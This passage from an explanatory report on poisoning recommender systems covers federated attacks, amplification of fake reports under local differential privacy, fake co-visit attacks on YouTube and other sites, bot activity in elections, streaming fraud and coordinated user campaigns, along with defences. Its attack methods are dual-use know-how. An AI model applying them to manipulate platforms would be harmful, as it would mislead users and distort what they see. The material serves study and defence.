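| Task | No attack | False data from 0.1% | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust. These results support that description for false data, but less so for false updates, which reduced accuracy by ten points on FEMNIST with a tenth as many attackers. Their case is stronger for systems with simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update. In most tests of these systems, accuracy fell by less than one point even when 1% of participants were attackers.

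These measurements are consistent with the attacks on recommenders, which have a different aim. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which can stay almost the same while one obscure item rises to the top of everyone's list. FedRecAttack, for example, reduced recommendation accuracy by less than 2.5%. The tasks also differ in structure, since every phone's handwriting helps to train the same parameters, while an obscure film's embedding may depend on a few people.

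The underlying disagreement is about who can send a false update. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps out mass fake accounts, and say that an operator with millions of them should fix that problem before using federated learning. Yin and colleagues assume that an attacker can use one device to impersonate many users. If the server accepts updates only from an unmodified app on a verified phone, fake accounts can falsify little except their data, and false data had almost no effect in the tests of PoisonFRS. If the server instead accepts updates from any software that follows the protocol, sending a false gradient is no harder than registering an account.

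Neither side tested its assumption on a working recommender. The attacks were simulations on public datasets, some with fewer than a thousand users. The estimates of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among specialists in federated learning.

### Recommenders without a central trainer

Some designs go further and let phones exchange gradients directly. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (Zheng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the server's only role is to match each person with the 50 others whose item embeddings are most similar. A false gradient therefore goes to a few neighbours instead of entering a model that everyone receives.

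This makes attacks designed for federated systems much weaker. With 1% of users malicious, the best one that Zheng and colleagues adapted put the target in the top 20 for 15% of people on MovieLens-1M and 3% on Amazon music data. Their own attack, PAMN, reached 86% and 92%. Each malicious account uses its neighbours' gradients to keep resembling them. The attack also keeps the malicious accounts different from one another, so that the server matches them with a wide range of people.

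On MovieLens-1M, 60 malicious accounts with 50 neighbours each can send gradients to at most 3,000 people at a time, or half of the users. The promotion must have spread beyond them, presumably because the server periodically reassigned neighbours and other users' phones passed on what they had learned from the malicious accounts. When 0.2% of users were malicious, the target's exposure remained low.

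This design has no server that can filter the gradients, so each phone has to protect itself without knowing which of its neighbours are malicious or which item they want to promote. Zheng and colleagues found that phones could greatly reduce that item's exposure by limiting the size of incoming gradients and using only the largest tenth of them, with little loss of accuracy.

### Noise added on the device

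Local differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to their data before it leaves the device. Google has used it to collect the default homepages of Chrome users, and Apple to find popular emojis. The formal condition is that for any two items a and b, and any possible report,

P(report | a) ≤ e^ε × P(report | b)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, because the report reveals less about which item the person has.

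Suppose 1,000 people each have one favourite among 100 videos. Each phone reports the true favourite with probability p = 11/110, or 10%, and each of the other 99 videos with probability q = 1/110. The collector can't trust any single report, but can correct the total:

estimated share = (share of reports naming the video − q) / (p − q)

If 20 people favour video T, the estimate is 2% on average. An attacker adds 50 fake accounts that always report T and skip the noise. The correction gives each report of T a lot of weight to make up for the fans' reports that were mostly lost in the noise. Each fake account therefore counts as (1 − q) / (p − q) = 10.9 genuine fans, and the estimate rises to (20 + 50 × 10.9) / 1,050, or 54%. Without noise, the same accounts would have raised it to only 6.7%. If phones reported the truth half the time, each fake account would count as two fans and the estimate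 would be 11.5%.

Cao and colleagues proved that more sophisticated versions of the technique also have this conflict between privacy and security. In their tests, fake users made up 5% of the total and got ten randomly chosen items onto the collector's list of the 15 most common.

Defences worked for some versions but not others. In one, each user sends a long string of ones and zeros, and the collector could identify nearly all the fake users from patterns in their strings. In another, the combined estimated share of the ten items rose by 43 percentage points even after the collector removed suspicious users and rescaled the estimates. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) improves detection by comparing users' reports with the pattern honest noise should produce. This method can't identify individual fake users when each reports a single value, though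 an attack may still show up in the overall statistics.

These experiments concern counts of items, not trained recommenders. A platform that compiled its list of popular videos this way would be directly exposed, but the studies don't show how much the noise would amplify an attack on a trained model. In FedRecAttack's tests, honest users' phones also added noise to their gradients, which Rong and colleagues note makes false gradients harder to recognise.

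### Which exposure comes from which choice?

The table separates the exposures by the design choice that creates them.

| Exposure | Cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| False activity changes other people's recommendations | Open participation and a shared model | Closed membership, or no learning across users |
| One breach reveals everyone's history | Central collection | Leaving histories on devices |
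| An insider adds rows to everyone's log | Central collection | Leaving histories on devices, though insiders could still alter the model |
| Participants send false gradients | Training on devices | Central training, or proof that each device computed correctly |
| Attackers receive the item embeddings in every round | Training on devices | Central training |
| Each fake report counts as many genuine ones | Noise added on devices | Noise added by a trusted operator after collection |

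Central collection does expose the training pipeline to theft and insiders. But the most direct way to poison a recommender is to register accounts and use them dishonestly, which works on any system that learns from strangers, whether or not it collects their data centrally. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely when banks or hospitals train a model together, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. A video app that anyone can join lacks these protections.

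For a platform with open registration, a central recommender whose operator guards its log is probably harder to poison than a federated one that accepts unverified updates. In the experiments, false gradients were more effective than false data, and a central operator can also compare accounts and retrain. The evidence is indirect, because the studies didn't test the same attacker against well-defended central and federated versions of one recommender. People may still have good reasons to prefer federated learning, since it keeps their viewing histories on their own phones, but protection from poisoning is a reason only if the server can verify the updates it receives.

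## Has it happened on working platforms?

People have certainly faked activity on working platforms, and researchers have used fake visits to change the recommendations on several large sites. Public evidence that false activity biased a trained model is much scarcer. A case may show any of the following:

- False activity inflated a counter, such as the number of views under a video.
- Genuine users received different recommendations.
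- The model learned to score an item differently because of the false activity.

A video's view count can rise without affecting the model, because the operator may display views that it leaves out of the training data. Recommendations can also change while the model stays the same. A trending page may simply rank videos by recent views, and a personal feed will change if someone tampers with the user's history.

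### Tampering with one person's history

Xing, Meng and colleagues showed in *Take This Personally* (2013) that profile pollution could change what YouTube, Amazon and Google's search engine offered a particular person. They used a web page that made the person's browser send background requests to these sites, a technique called cross-site request forgery.

The attack changed recommendations on working services but did not alter the shared model. Yang and colleagues point out that it is hard to carry out on a large scale. It also can't change the list of recommendations shown beside an item, because the attacker doesn't control which item the person is looking at.

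Browsers have since partly blocked this method. Chrome, for example, now withholds a site's login cookies from many requests that start on another site, unless the site that set the cookies asks for them. Without them, the site can't connect the forged request with the visitor's account.

### Three weeks with one computer

Yang and colleagues tested whether fake co-visits could change the recommendation lists that everyone sees on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. To fake a co-visit, a single eight-core server opened the pages of two items one after the other in the same browser session. It did this at irregular intervals, through a VPN that hid its address and cost about $10 a month. The researchers spent a week estimating numbers that the sites didn't publish, then attacked for three weeks. On each site they picked 40 items at random and tried to promote 20 and demote the other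 20.

On YouTube, the server added about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, playing each video for about three minutes so that YouTube would be more likely to count the visit. By the end, each promoted video appeared, on average, among the nine recommendations shown during playback of more than 200 other videos. The attack worked on more than half of the videos the researchers had chosen as anchors, and it removed the demoted videos from more than half of the recommendation lists they had chosen.

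The anchor videos for each target already had more than 600,000 views in total, or roughly 3,000 per anchor. The researchers chose anchors with between 500 and 10,000 views because more popular ones would have needed more computing power or time. The total doesn't measure how many people saw the target, and the researchers couldn't see how many later noticed or clicked on the promoted videos.

The other sites were harder to attack, partly because they didn't display how often people had visited each item. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so Yang and colleagues created ten fake accounts, but they still succeeded with a smaller share of their anchors than on YouTube. On Yelp, the promoted restaurants appeared beside more than 20 others on average, but some entries in the lists never moved. They suspected that those restaurants had paid for their places. On LinkedIn,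 they used five real people's accounts and added each promoted person to about 15 more lists.

Amazon showed "People who viewed this also viewed" only for items with few recent sales. Once an item sold better, Amazon replaced the list with one based on purchases, which an attacker can influence only by buying things. The researchers excluded items from their results if Amazon had replaced the list.

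A co-visit recommender's learned model is its table of counts, so a changed recommendation list is good evidence that the model has changed. YouTube and Amazon had both published descriptions of such recommenders. The researchers relied on labels such as "People also viewed" to identify them on eBay, Yelp and LinkedIn.

Another test on YouTube supports the same conclusion. The researchers created 25 victim accounts, had each watch up to 100 random videos, and let YouTube build recommendations for them. Then, without using these accounts, they added fake co-visits between a target video and videos that the accounts had publicly liked or subscribed to. The more fake co-visits they added, the more of the accounts had the target among their top ten recommendations. Xing and colleagues had needed to alter the victim's history to get this effect, but this attack left it unchanged.

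The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers never saw the sites' counts and report no comparison with similar videos they left alone. They picked anchors with similar keywords or from the same category as the target, so a few of the placements might have happened anyway, though chance is unlikely to explain hundreds of them.

### Would the same attack work now?

By the time Yang and colleagues published their results, Google had described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube. The researchers wrote that they didn't know whether their attack would work against it. They had reported the attack to the companies but don't describe any response.

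Newer models still learn which items go together, as the AlignPoison tests showed, so a current platform could have a related weakness. But its model would also use many other signals, and its operator might discard visits that YouTube counted a decade ago. None of the five sites used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from software, during the 2017 paper's tests. The results are strong evidence about how the sites worked then, but only weak evidence about how any of them works today.

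### TikTok and the Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. Intelligence documents that Romania's presidency declassified that month described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had barely been used until 11 November.

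Romanian authorities also sent classified documents to the European Commission. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), the documents reported massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, which bot networks allegedly helped amplify. TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed specifically at Romanians during 2024. That supports the claim that people ran deceptive accounts, but it doesn't show how far TikTok's feed spread their videos.

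In December 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to elections, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

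The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said officials were asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence. He said elections elsewhere in Europe could also provide evidence, and that the Commission only wanted to make sure the result reflected the voters' choice, not to decide who should win.

A decision against TikTok wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had poisoned its recommender, because the company could break the law by assessing the risk badly even if the fake accounts had no effect on the model. It could also comply with the law and still miss a successful attack.

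The Romanian election case is easy to confuse with a separate, preliminary finding from November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises the concern that people who watch videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. That finding is about how people's own activity affects their own feeds, and it doesn't concern the Romanian election.

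The published evidence on Romania shows only coordinated and probably inflated activity. Fake accounts may have helped get Georgescu's videos into more people's feeds, but genuine supporters may have too, and view counts don't show how much each group contributed.

Reports from neighbouring Moldova have the same gap. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova’s elections* describes a network of 128 TikTok accounts that used "tactics to manipulate algorithms". One apparent bot in the network posted 140 comments in a few weeks, about half of them on AI-generated videos from two other accounts. This may have been an attempt to influence the feed. To show that it worked, the journalists would have needed to know how often TikTok recommended the videos and how often it would have done so without the comments.

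### Fake listeners and real royalties

The best-documented fraud with fake plays made money from royalties and didn't need to influence a recommender. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to play AI-generated songs on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. According to the indictment, Smith collected more than $10 million in royalties over several years.

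According to the indictment, Smith estimated that in 2017 he had 1,040 bot accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes. At half a cent per play, the total of 661,440 plays a day would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

Prosecutors said that Smith spread the plays over thousands of songs because a billion plays of one song would have looked suspicious. If he had spread a day's plays evenly over 10,000 songs, each would have received only 66. He could still make money with so few plays per song because the services paid for every play they accepted.

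The case clearly shows inflated play counts, but the charges don't concern what the services recommended to genuine listeners. Some of the plays may have entered training data. If so, a model might mainly have learned to associate Smith's songs with one another, because the same bots played them. Someone who wanted to reach a popular singer's fans would have had the bots play that singer's songs too, just as bandwagon profiles include popular items.

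Fraud of this kind has continued. The French streaming service Deezer estimated in June 2025 that up to 70% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, although these tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of all plays. Deezer also said it excluded these tracks from its algorithmic recommendations. Under that rule, fake plays could raise such a track's play count without getting it recommended.

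### Views without likes on X

Before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, accounts on X posted AI-generated videos in which celebrities seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) covered 16 of the videos. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, had linked the accounts to a Russian network it calls Matryoshka.

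In October, Bloomberg reported that bots were inflating the view counts on these posts. According to Meduza's summary of the findings, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), a clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped rising. The posts received almost no likes or reposts.

This is good evidence that the view counts were inflated, and it suggests that X's recommender didn't promote the posts. If the feed had shown a clip to a growing number of real users, its views would probably have kept rising after the first hour, and at least some people would have liked or reposted it.

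The fake views could even have lowered the posts' ranking, which depends on predicted reactions such as likes. If the training data contained 200,000 views of a clip and 20 likes, the model would learn that only one viewer in 10,000 likes it. X may have excluded the fake views from training, in which case they would have had no effect. The people behind the campaign might still have found a high view count useful, since it could make a clip look popular to users, journalists or whoever was paying for the work.

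Before the 2024 election, bots seem to have added fake likes and reposts to videos about supposed election fraud. None of the videos examined in DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) had reached 7,000 views. One had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. Others had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all apparently from a bot network. Fake likes and reposts are closer to data poisoning than views alone are, but the low view counts suggest that they had done little to spread these videos by the time DFRLab looked.

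Large view counts aren't always fake. Meduza also describes a post from Storm-1516, a different Russian operation, that received more than 1.3 million views in October 2026. Bloomberg's findings cover only the Matryoshka posts, so we can't tell from them how many of those views were genuine or how many came through recommendations.

### How many fake accounts do platforms remove?

Fake engagement is easy to buy. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies communications and propaganda, regularly buys some to see how platforms respond. In a test on seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts that the centre identified, the highest rate it had recorded. Results varied a lot between platforms, however.

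Sellers can therefore supply far more accounts than the few hundred used in most of the simulated attacks. But each account in the test delivered only about three units of engagement on average. The stronger attacks also depend on accounts with carefully chosen histories, which a buyer of likes doesn't normally get. The test shows how many accounts the platforms removed, but not whether they removed those accounts' likes from the training data.

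Platforms' own figures are harder to interpret. Meta reported acting against about a billion fake accounts on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, and estimated that around 3% of monthly active accounts were fake. That percentage is higher than the poisoning ratio in many experiments, but the accounts belonged to many people with different aims, so only a tiny fraction would have promoted any one item. Account counts also don't measure how much activity fake accounts added to the log, since an account blocked at registration added none and one that survived for six months may have added a great deal.

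*LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that LinkedIn took significantly more action against automated and AI-generated comments and profiles in the EU during the first half of 2026. This could mean that there were more fakes, that LinkedIn got better at finding them, or that it applied its rules more strictly.

According to Hutchinson's figures, LinkedIn had 56.5 million active users in the EU, about 30% of its members there. If 100,000 fake accounts were all active, they would equal about 0.05% of members but 0.18% of active users. The share of active users is more relevant to poisoning, because members who never open the app add nothing to the interaction log.

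### What would show that training was affected?

To show that false activity biased a model, someone has to compare that model with the one the same training pipeline would have produced without the activity. Outsiders rarely have the data to do this.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public counts over time | A suspicious rise in views or likes | Anyone, if the platform displays them |
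| Recommendations to test accounts | What the platform recommends to accounts with known histories | Researchers, if the platform doesn't block them |
| Records of what each user was shown, and by which part of the system | How many genuine users saw an item because of the recommender | The operator |
| The interaction log, a list of the fake accounts and the training pipeline | Whether the fake accounts' activity changed the model | The operator |

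Suppose an operator discovers 5,000 fake accounts that promoted one video. It trains the model several times with their activity and several times without it, keeping everything else the same. The video is in the top 20 for 0.50% of genuine users when the activity is included and 0.30% when it is removed. Repeated runs of the same version differ by only 0.02 percentage points, so the operator can attribute the difference to the fake accounts. On a platform with 10 million users, that difference amounts to 20,000 people.

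The full effect may be larger, because both versions still learn from genuine views that the poisoned model prompted. A quicker check is to compare scores for the same users from copies of the model saved before and after the campaign. But a candidate's videos are also likely to gain genuine viewers in the last week of an election, and this comparison can't separate that change from the effect of the bots.

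Outside researchers could use test accounts to test whether false activity changes a platform's recommendations. They could choose 40 similar videos, give false activity to a random half, and see which ones the platform recommended to accounts that had never interacted with any of them. Choosing the half at random would address the main weakness of the 2017 tests. However, the researchers could not tell whether any effect came from training or from the system ranking videos by recent popularity. The experiment would also break most platforms' terms of service and show the promoted videos to real people.

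Most outside researchers look for fake accounts instead, and even that has become harder. Arab News' *’Sleeper agent’ bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* describes hundreds of pro-Russian accounts, some of which regularly posted about sports and cryptocurrency to disguise their purpose. It also mentions the restrictions X has placed on data since Musk bought the company. DiResta (2026), who helped run one of the research partnerships that studied the 2020 election, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the United States has dismantled much of its infrastructure for countering disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

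Under the DSA, vetted researchers can ask the largest platforms for non-public data to study risks to elections, among other things. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it could raise both objections to a request for an interaction log that marks the fake accounts. Even with the log, researchers would need the training pipeline to make the comparison.

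The Commission has stronger powers, since it can order a platform to give it access to databases and algorithms and to explain how they work. In the Romanian case, it could in principle ask TikTok to retrain a copy of its model without the accounts the company removed and compare the results. Regnier didn't say whether it had asked for anything like this.

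## Is it poisoning when real users steer the model together?

Data poisoning, as defined at the start, doesn't require fake accounts. A fan who plays a singer's new song all night with the sound off is also supplying crafted training data. Most people would still object more to a network of bots than to the fan. Whether an operator should treat the two differently depends on what real users do, how much they change the recommendations and who is harmed.

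### People who click for effect

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They built a music player and analysed the activity of 657 people, who listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. Those told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time.

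Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and moved through the songs faster. Because the songs were random, the experiment shows that people adapt their behaviour, but not that this gets them better recommendations.

Many participants said they did the same on real platforms. One often gave a thumbs-up to mediocre songs by artists they loved so that those artists would keep appearing. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that their feeds wouldn't fill up with those songs. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and on average it classified 47% of people as clearly strategic, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

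These people want to change their own feeds, but their clicks also train the model that serves everyone else. Some people intend to affect other users' feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom said they had interacted with something, or avoided it, for this purpose. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who followed accounts and shared their posts to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups.

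### One song in a playlist

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how fans could get a little-known artist's new song recommended to strangers. They used a public version of a transformer model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. The model takes the start of a playlist and recommends songs to follow it. They trained it on nearly a million playlists that US Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017, and treated each playlist as one user.

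Each fan adds the new song once to a playlist they already own and changes nothing else. The fans only have to decide where to put it. The model recommends a fixed number of songs, so a song that just misses the list gains nothing. Fans who scatter the song at random may make it a weak candidate in many contexts, when they need it to be a strong candidate in some. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested two ways to achieve this:

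- Fans put the new song right after the rarest song in their playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once, so a single placement can outweigh everything else the model has learned about what follows such a track.
- Fans pool their playlists, find the song that appears most often, and put the new song just before it each time. They then repeat this with the remaining playlists. The songs that lead up to a particular hit tend to have something in common, so the placements reinforce one another.

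Neither method requires knowing the model's parameters or design. A well-trained sequence model recommends songs that often follow similar songs in its training data, and the fans rely only on that.

The rare-song method requires an estimate of how popular each song is. The researchers used Spotify's visible play counts from 2024, although the playlists were at least six years older. With 1% of the playlists, fans who used these counts achieved over 85% of the effect they would have had with exact figures, and with 0.1% they achieved about half.

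The table gives exact figures for the rare-song method. Amplification is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed.

| Playlists changed | Share of total | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after rarest song | Test playlists that get the song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 | 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
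| About 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 | 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the song at the same position in every playlist, such as first or fourth, had almost no effect. The popular-song method worked better for larger groups. With 2% of the playlists, its amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of the test playlists.

The study's two headline figures have different baselines. The song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the training data, a ratio the paper calls amplification. The song also got up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in training. One passage reports the amplification of 25 for groups with as few as 60 playlists, while another reports it for 0.025% of playlists, or about 250. At that amplification, the song would be recommended for about 15 of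 the 10,000 test playlists in the smaller case and about 60 in the larger one.

Each recommendation of the new song takes the place of another song. In the tests, songs at all levels of popularity shared the losses, and no other song's exposure changed nearly as much as the new song's. The quality of recommendations hardly fell, overall or for the fans. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced one that suited the listener.

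The researchers simulated the fans by choosing playlists at random, whereas real fans of an artist probably have similar tastes. They also didn't test the method on a working service. The model would respond the same way if one person owned all 60 playlists, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that someone with many playlists could use the method for private gain. Popular artists could also use it to increase their lead.

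### What a group needs to succeed

The playlist study builds on a general theory from *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023). In the theory, a share α of users agree on a rule for changing their own data, and the platform trains on everyone's data. In the simplest case, the group plants a signal by having every member add the same unusual feature to their data, along with the label they want the model to associate with it. The group succeeds when the model gives that label to new data with the feature.

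If the model learns the data perfectly, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already has the signal. Δ is the largest gap, within that data, between the probabilities of the most common label and the label the group wants. Suppose 1% of users take part, one in 1,000 ordinary records has the signal, and Δ is 0.5. Then the success rate is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 95%. If one in 100 ordinary records has the signal, the guaranteed rate falls to about 50%. A small group can succeed if it chooses a signal that hardly anyone else uses, much as the fans do when they place a song after a rare one.

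Hardt and colleagues tested whether users could steer a model together, using one that assigns skills to freelancers' résumés. Group members inserted an unusual dash every 20 words in their own résumés and changed the label to a chosen skill. Fewer than 125 altered résumés out of 25,000 were enough to make the model consistently assign that skill to new résumés with the dash. Members who could change only the text needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, and even then the model didn't reliably rank that skill first.

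Success also depends on how long the platform trains its model. The résumé model was harder to steer after less training, because it had not yet learned such a rare pattern. Similarly, in the playlist study, the rare-song method with 0.1% of the playlists had an amplification of 0.02 after one pass through the training data and 16 after 18 passes. An operator could resist small groups by training less, but its recommendations would get worse.

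The guarantee doesn't apply directly to a fan campaign, because fans have to influence recommendations for strangers who have planted nothing, while a freelancer benefits from a dash they put in their own résumé.

A group also has to persuade people to join. Suppose full success is worth 1 to each person, the trouble of taking part is equivalent to losing 0.1, and people who stay out still get 80% of the benefit. Joining then adds only 20% of the benefit, so it is worth the trouble only when the success rate is above 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%. Somebody may have to pay or inspire the early members. A click farm avoids this problem by paying its workers.

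### Rival groups and platforms that respond

Several groups may try to steer the same model. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. In one case, each group succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone, but success fell to nearly 25% when both acted. The groups had chosen different characters and target labels, but the software that splits text into units for the model treated the two characters as identical.

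Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed film ratings on MovieLens-100K. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, as did two that demoted different films. When one group promoted and the other demoted, they made each other less effective, even though the researchers had drawn them from people with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

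*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to any number of groups. Suppose a group supplies 1% of the data, all with one pattern and one label. A rival supplies 0.6% with the same pattern and a different label, and ordinary data with the pattern favours the rival's label by another 0.2% of the total. The first group still wins by 0.2 percentage points, if sampling error and imperfect training don't use up the margin. If the rival wanted the same label, its 0.6% would help the first group. Each group can calculate its own guarantee with only partial knowledge of the others, but the less it knows, the weaker the guarantee.

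Operators can also make groups less effective without trying to. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studied platforms that protect privacy during training. The operator shrinks any gradient above a set length and adds random noise to the total, so that no single record has much effect on the model. The method doesn't distinguish between fans, bots and people with unusual tastes. The study found that it reduces a group's influence, so the group needs more members to achieve the same result. By contrast, noise that phones add before they report can magnify the effect of fake reports.

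### Withholding data

Users can also put pressure on a platform by giving it less data. Hardt and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Vincent and others on "data strikes", in which people stop contributing data, and on "data leverage", a broader idea that includes reducing or redirecting what they contribute.

In the earlier example with one-number embeddings, an item with five ratings of 2 had a predicted rating of 1.67. If four of the five people withdraw their ratings, the prediction falls to 1. If four of 100 people withdraw theirs, it stays at 1.98. A strike therefore has the most effect on items that few other people use, and the people it harms most may be those who share the strikers' tastes.

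Someone who deletes their account and history supplies no data, so a complete strike isn't data poisoning. It's less clear whether a selective boycott is. Suppose people stop playing one singer but otherwise use a music service as usual. A model that learns from what users don't play, as WRMF does, will learn from the boycott and may recommend the singer less to others whose tastes are similar to the boycotters'.

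### Four ways to draw the line

An operator needs a way to decide which campaigns to stop. The table applies four tests to typical cases. In these cases, the fans, boycotters and reporters each use one account of their own, and the click farm controls the accounts it sells plays from.

| Test | Fan campaign | Paid click farm | Boycott | Mass reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a different real person behind each account? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
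| Does the activity reflect a sincere preference? | Partly: fans like the song but choose its position for effect | No | Yes, though it may concern the singer's conduct, not the music | Only if people believe the post breaks the rules |
| Do the platform's rules allow it? | Depends on its rules about coordination | Not if it bans fake accounts | Usually, since nobody has to play a song | Honest reports yes, knowingly false ones probably not |
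| Whom does it harm? | Many other artists, slightly | Competing artists, and listeners who get worse recommendations | One singer | One person, who may have broken no rule |

The justification for the identity test is that someone with 500 accounts has 500 times the say of someone with one. The test catches the click farm in the table, but not one that pays real listeners to use their own accounts. It also permits mass reporting by real people.

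Sincerity is a poor test for an operator to enforce, because the operator can't see people's motives. The person who gave mediocre songs a thumbs-up to keep hearing the artists would fail it, and if nearly half of users sometimes click to influence their recommendations, so would a great deal of other ordinary behaviour.

Rules are easier to check, but the operator writes them. A company could ban organised boycotts of its products, but few people would call a boycott poisoning just because it broke that ban. Karan and colleagues make a related objection to calling users "attackers" and operators "defenders", because the terms imply that the system is good for everyone and worth defending.

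Every promotion reduces someone else's exposure, so lost exposure alone can't count as harm. It matters more how concentrated the loss is and whether the target could have avoided it. By that standard, the playlist campaign does little harm, while mass reporting can take away much of one person's audience, as in the complaint about Twitter. A boycott also concentrates its harm, but boycotters mainly withhold their own attention, which they don't owe to anyone. People who report a post are trying to stop others from seeing it.

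The most sensible approach is to consider both whether accounts are fake and whether their activity does harm. An operator can reject activity from fake accounts whatever its purpose, and limit the harm real users can do to a particular target. Fan campaigns and boycotts would remain acceptable, even though participants in both may be acting to influence the model.

### Does removing unusual data silence minorities?

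Operators could avoid these judgements by removing data that looks unusual, but this can also remove real users with uncommon tastes. Suppose 2,000 of a platform's million users mostly watch videos in a small language. If a filter removes the 1% of accounts that least resemble the rest, it may remove all 2,000, and the model will then have very little data on what speakers of that language like. The filter may also keep fake profiles that an attacker has made to look typical.

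Minority users can get poor recommendations even without a filter. Fedorova and colleagues analysed recommenders that keep the strongest patterns in the ratings and discard the rest. When a majority and a minority like completely different items, the model may discard the minority's tastes and recommend the majority's favourites to everyone. Some majority users can correct this by rating a niche item higher than they think it deserves. Their ratings must be high enough for the model to keep the pattern, but not so high that it treats them as members of the minority.

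The researchers tested a similar campaign on data from 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. The simulated participants each shelved one little-recommended book, along with older books by some of the same authors. For each test reader, the model chose two books from a set of four, two that the reader had shelved and two by popular authors. Of the 15 test readers who had shelved Matthew Crow's book, the model recommended it to one before the campaign and to all 15 afterwards. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Fedorova and colleagues also argue that a platform may gain from such campaigns, because the campaigns improve recommendations and add activity that it can sell advertising against. A filter that removed the participants' odd choices would have undone the improvement.

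The argument against tolerating such campaigns is that this helps organised groups more than those in need. In the playlist study, about 200 fans who agreed on where to put a song got it recommended, while the same number who added it at random positions did not. People who like an obscure song but don't coordinate are in much the same position as the second group. The Goodreads minority also needed help from others, as the simulation enlisted 80% of the readers who preferred popular books. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller shares to work but didn't test any. A rule that permits campaigns does little for a minority that lacks such allies or anyone to coordinate it, but may greatly benefit a star with millions of fans.

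The reply is a good reason to limit how much any campaign can achieve, but not to remove people for having unusual tastes. An account's distance from the average is weak evidence of whether its owner is real, organised or harming anyone. Limiting each account's influence would restrain a large fan club without excluding the 2,000 speakers of a small language, as long as the model could still learn the speakers' shared tastes.

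## Can a platform find and remove false activity?

An operator can try to keep false activity out of the training data by making such activity harder to produce and by searching the interaction log for accounts that look fake. If some false activity gets through, the operator also has to repair the model that learned from it.

### Making accounts and actions expensive

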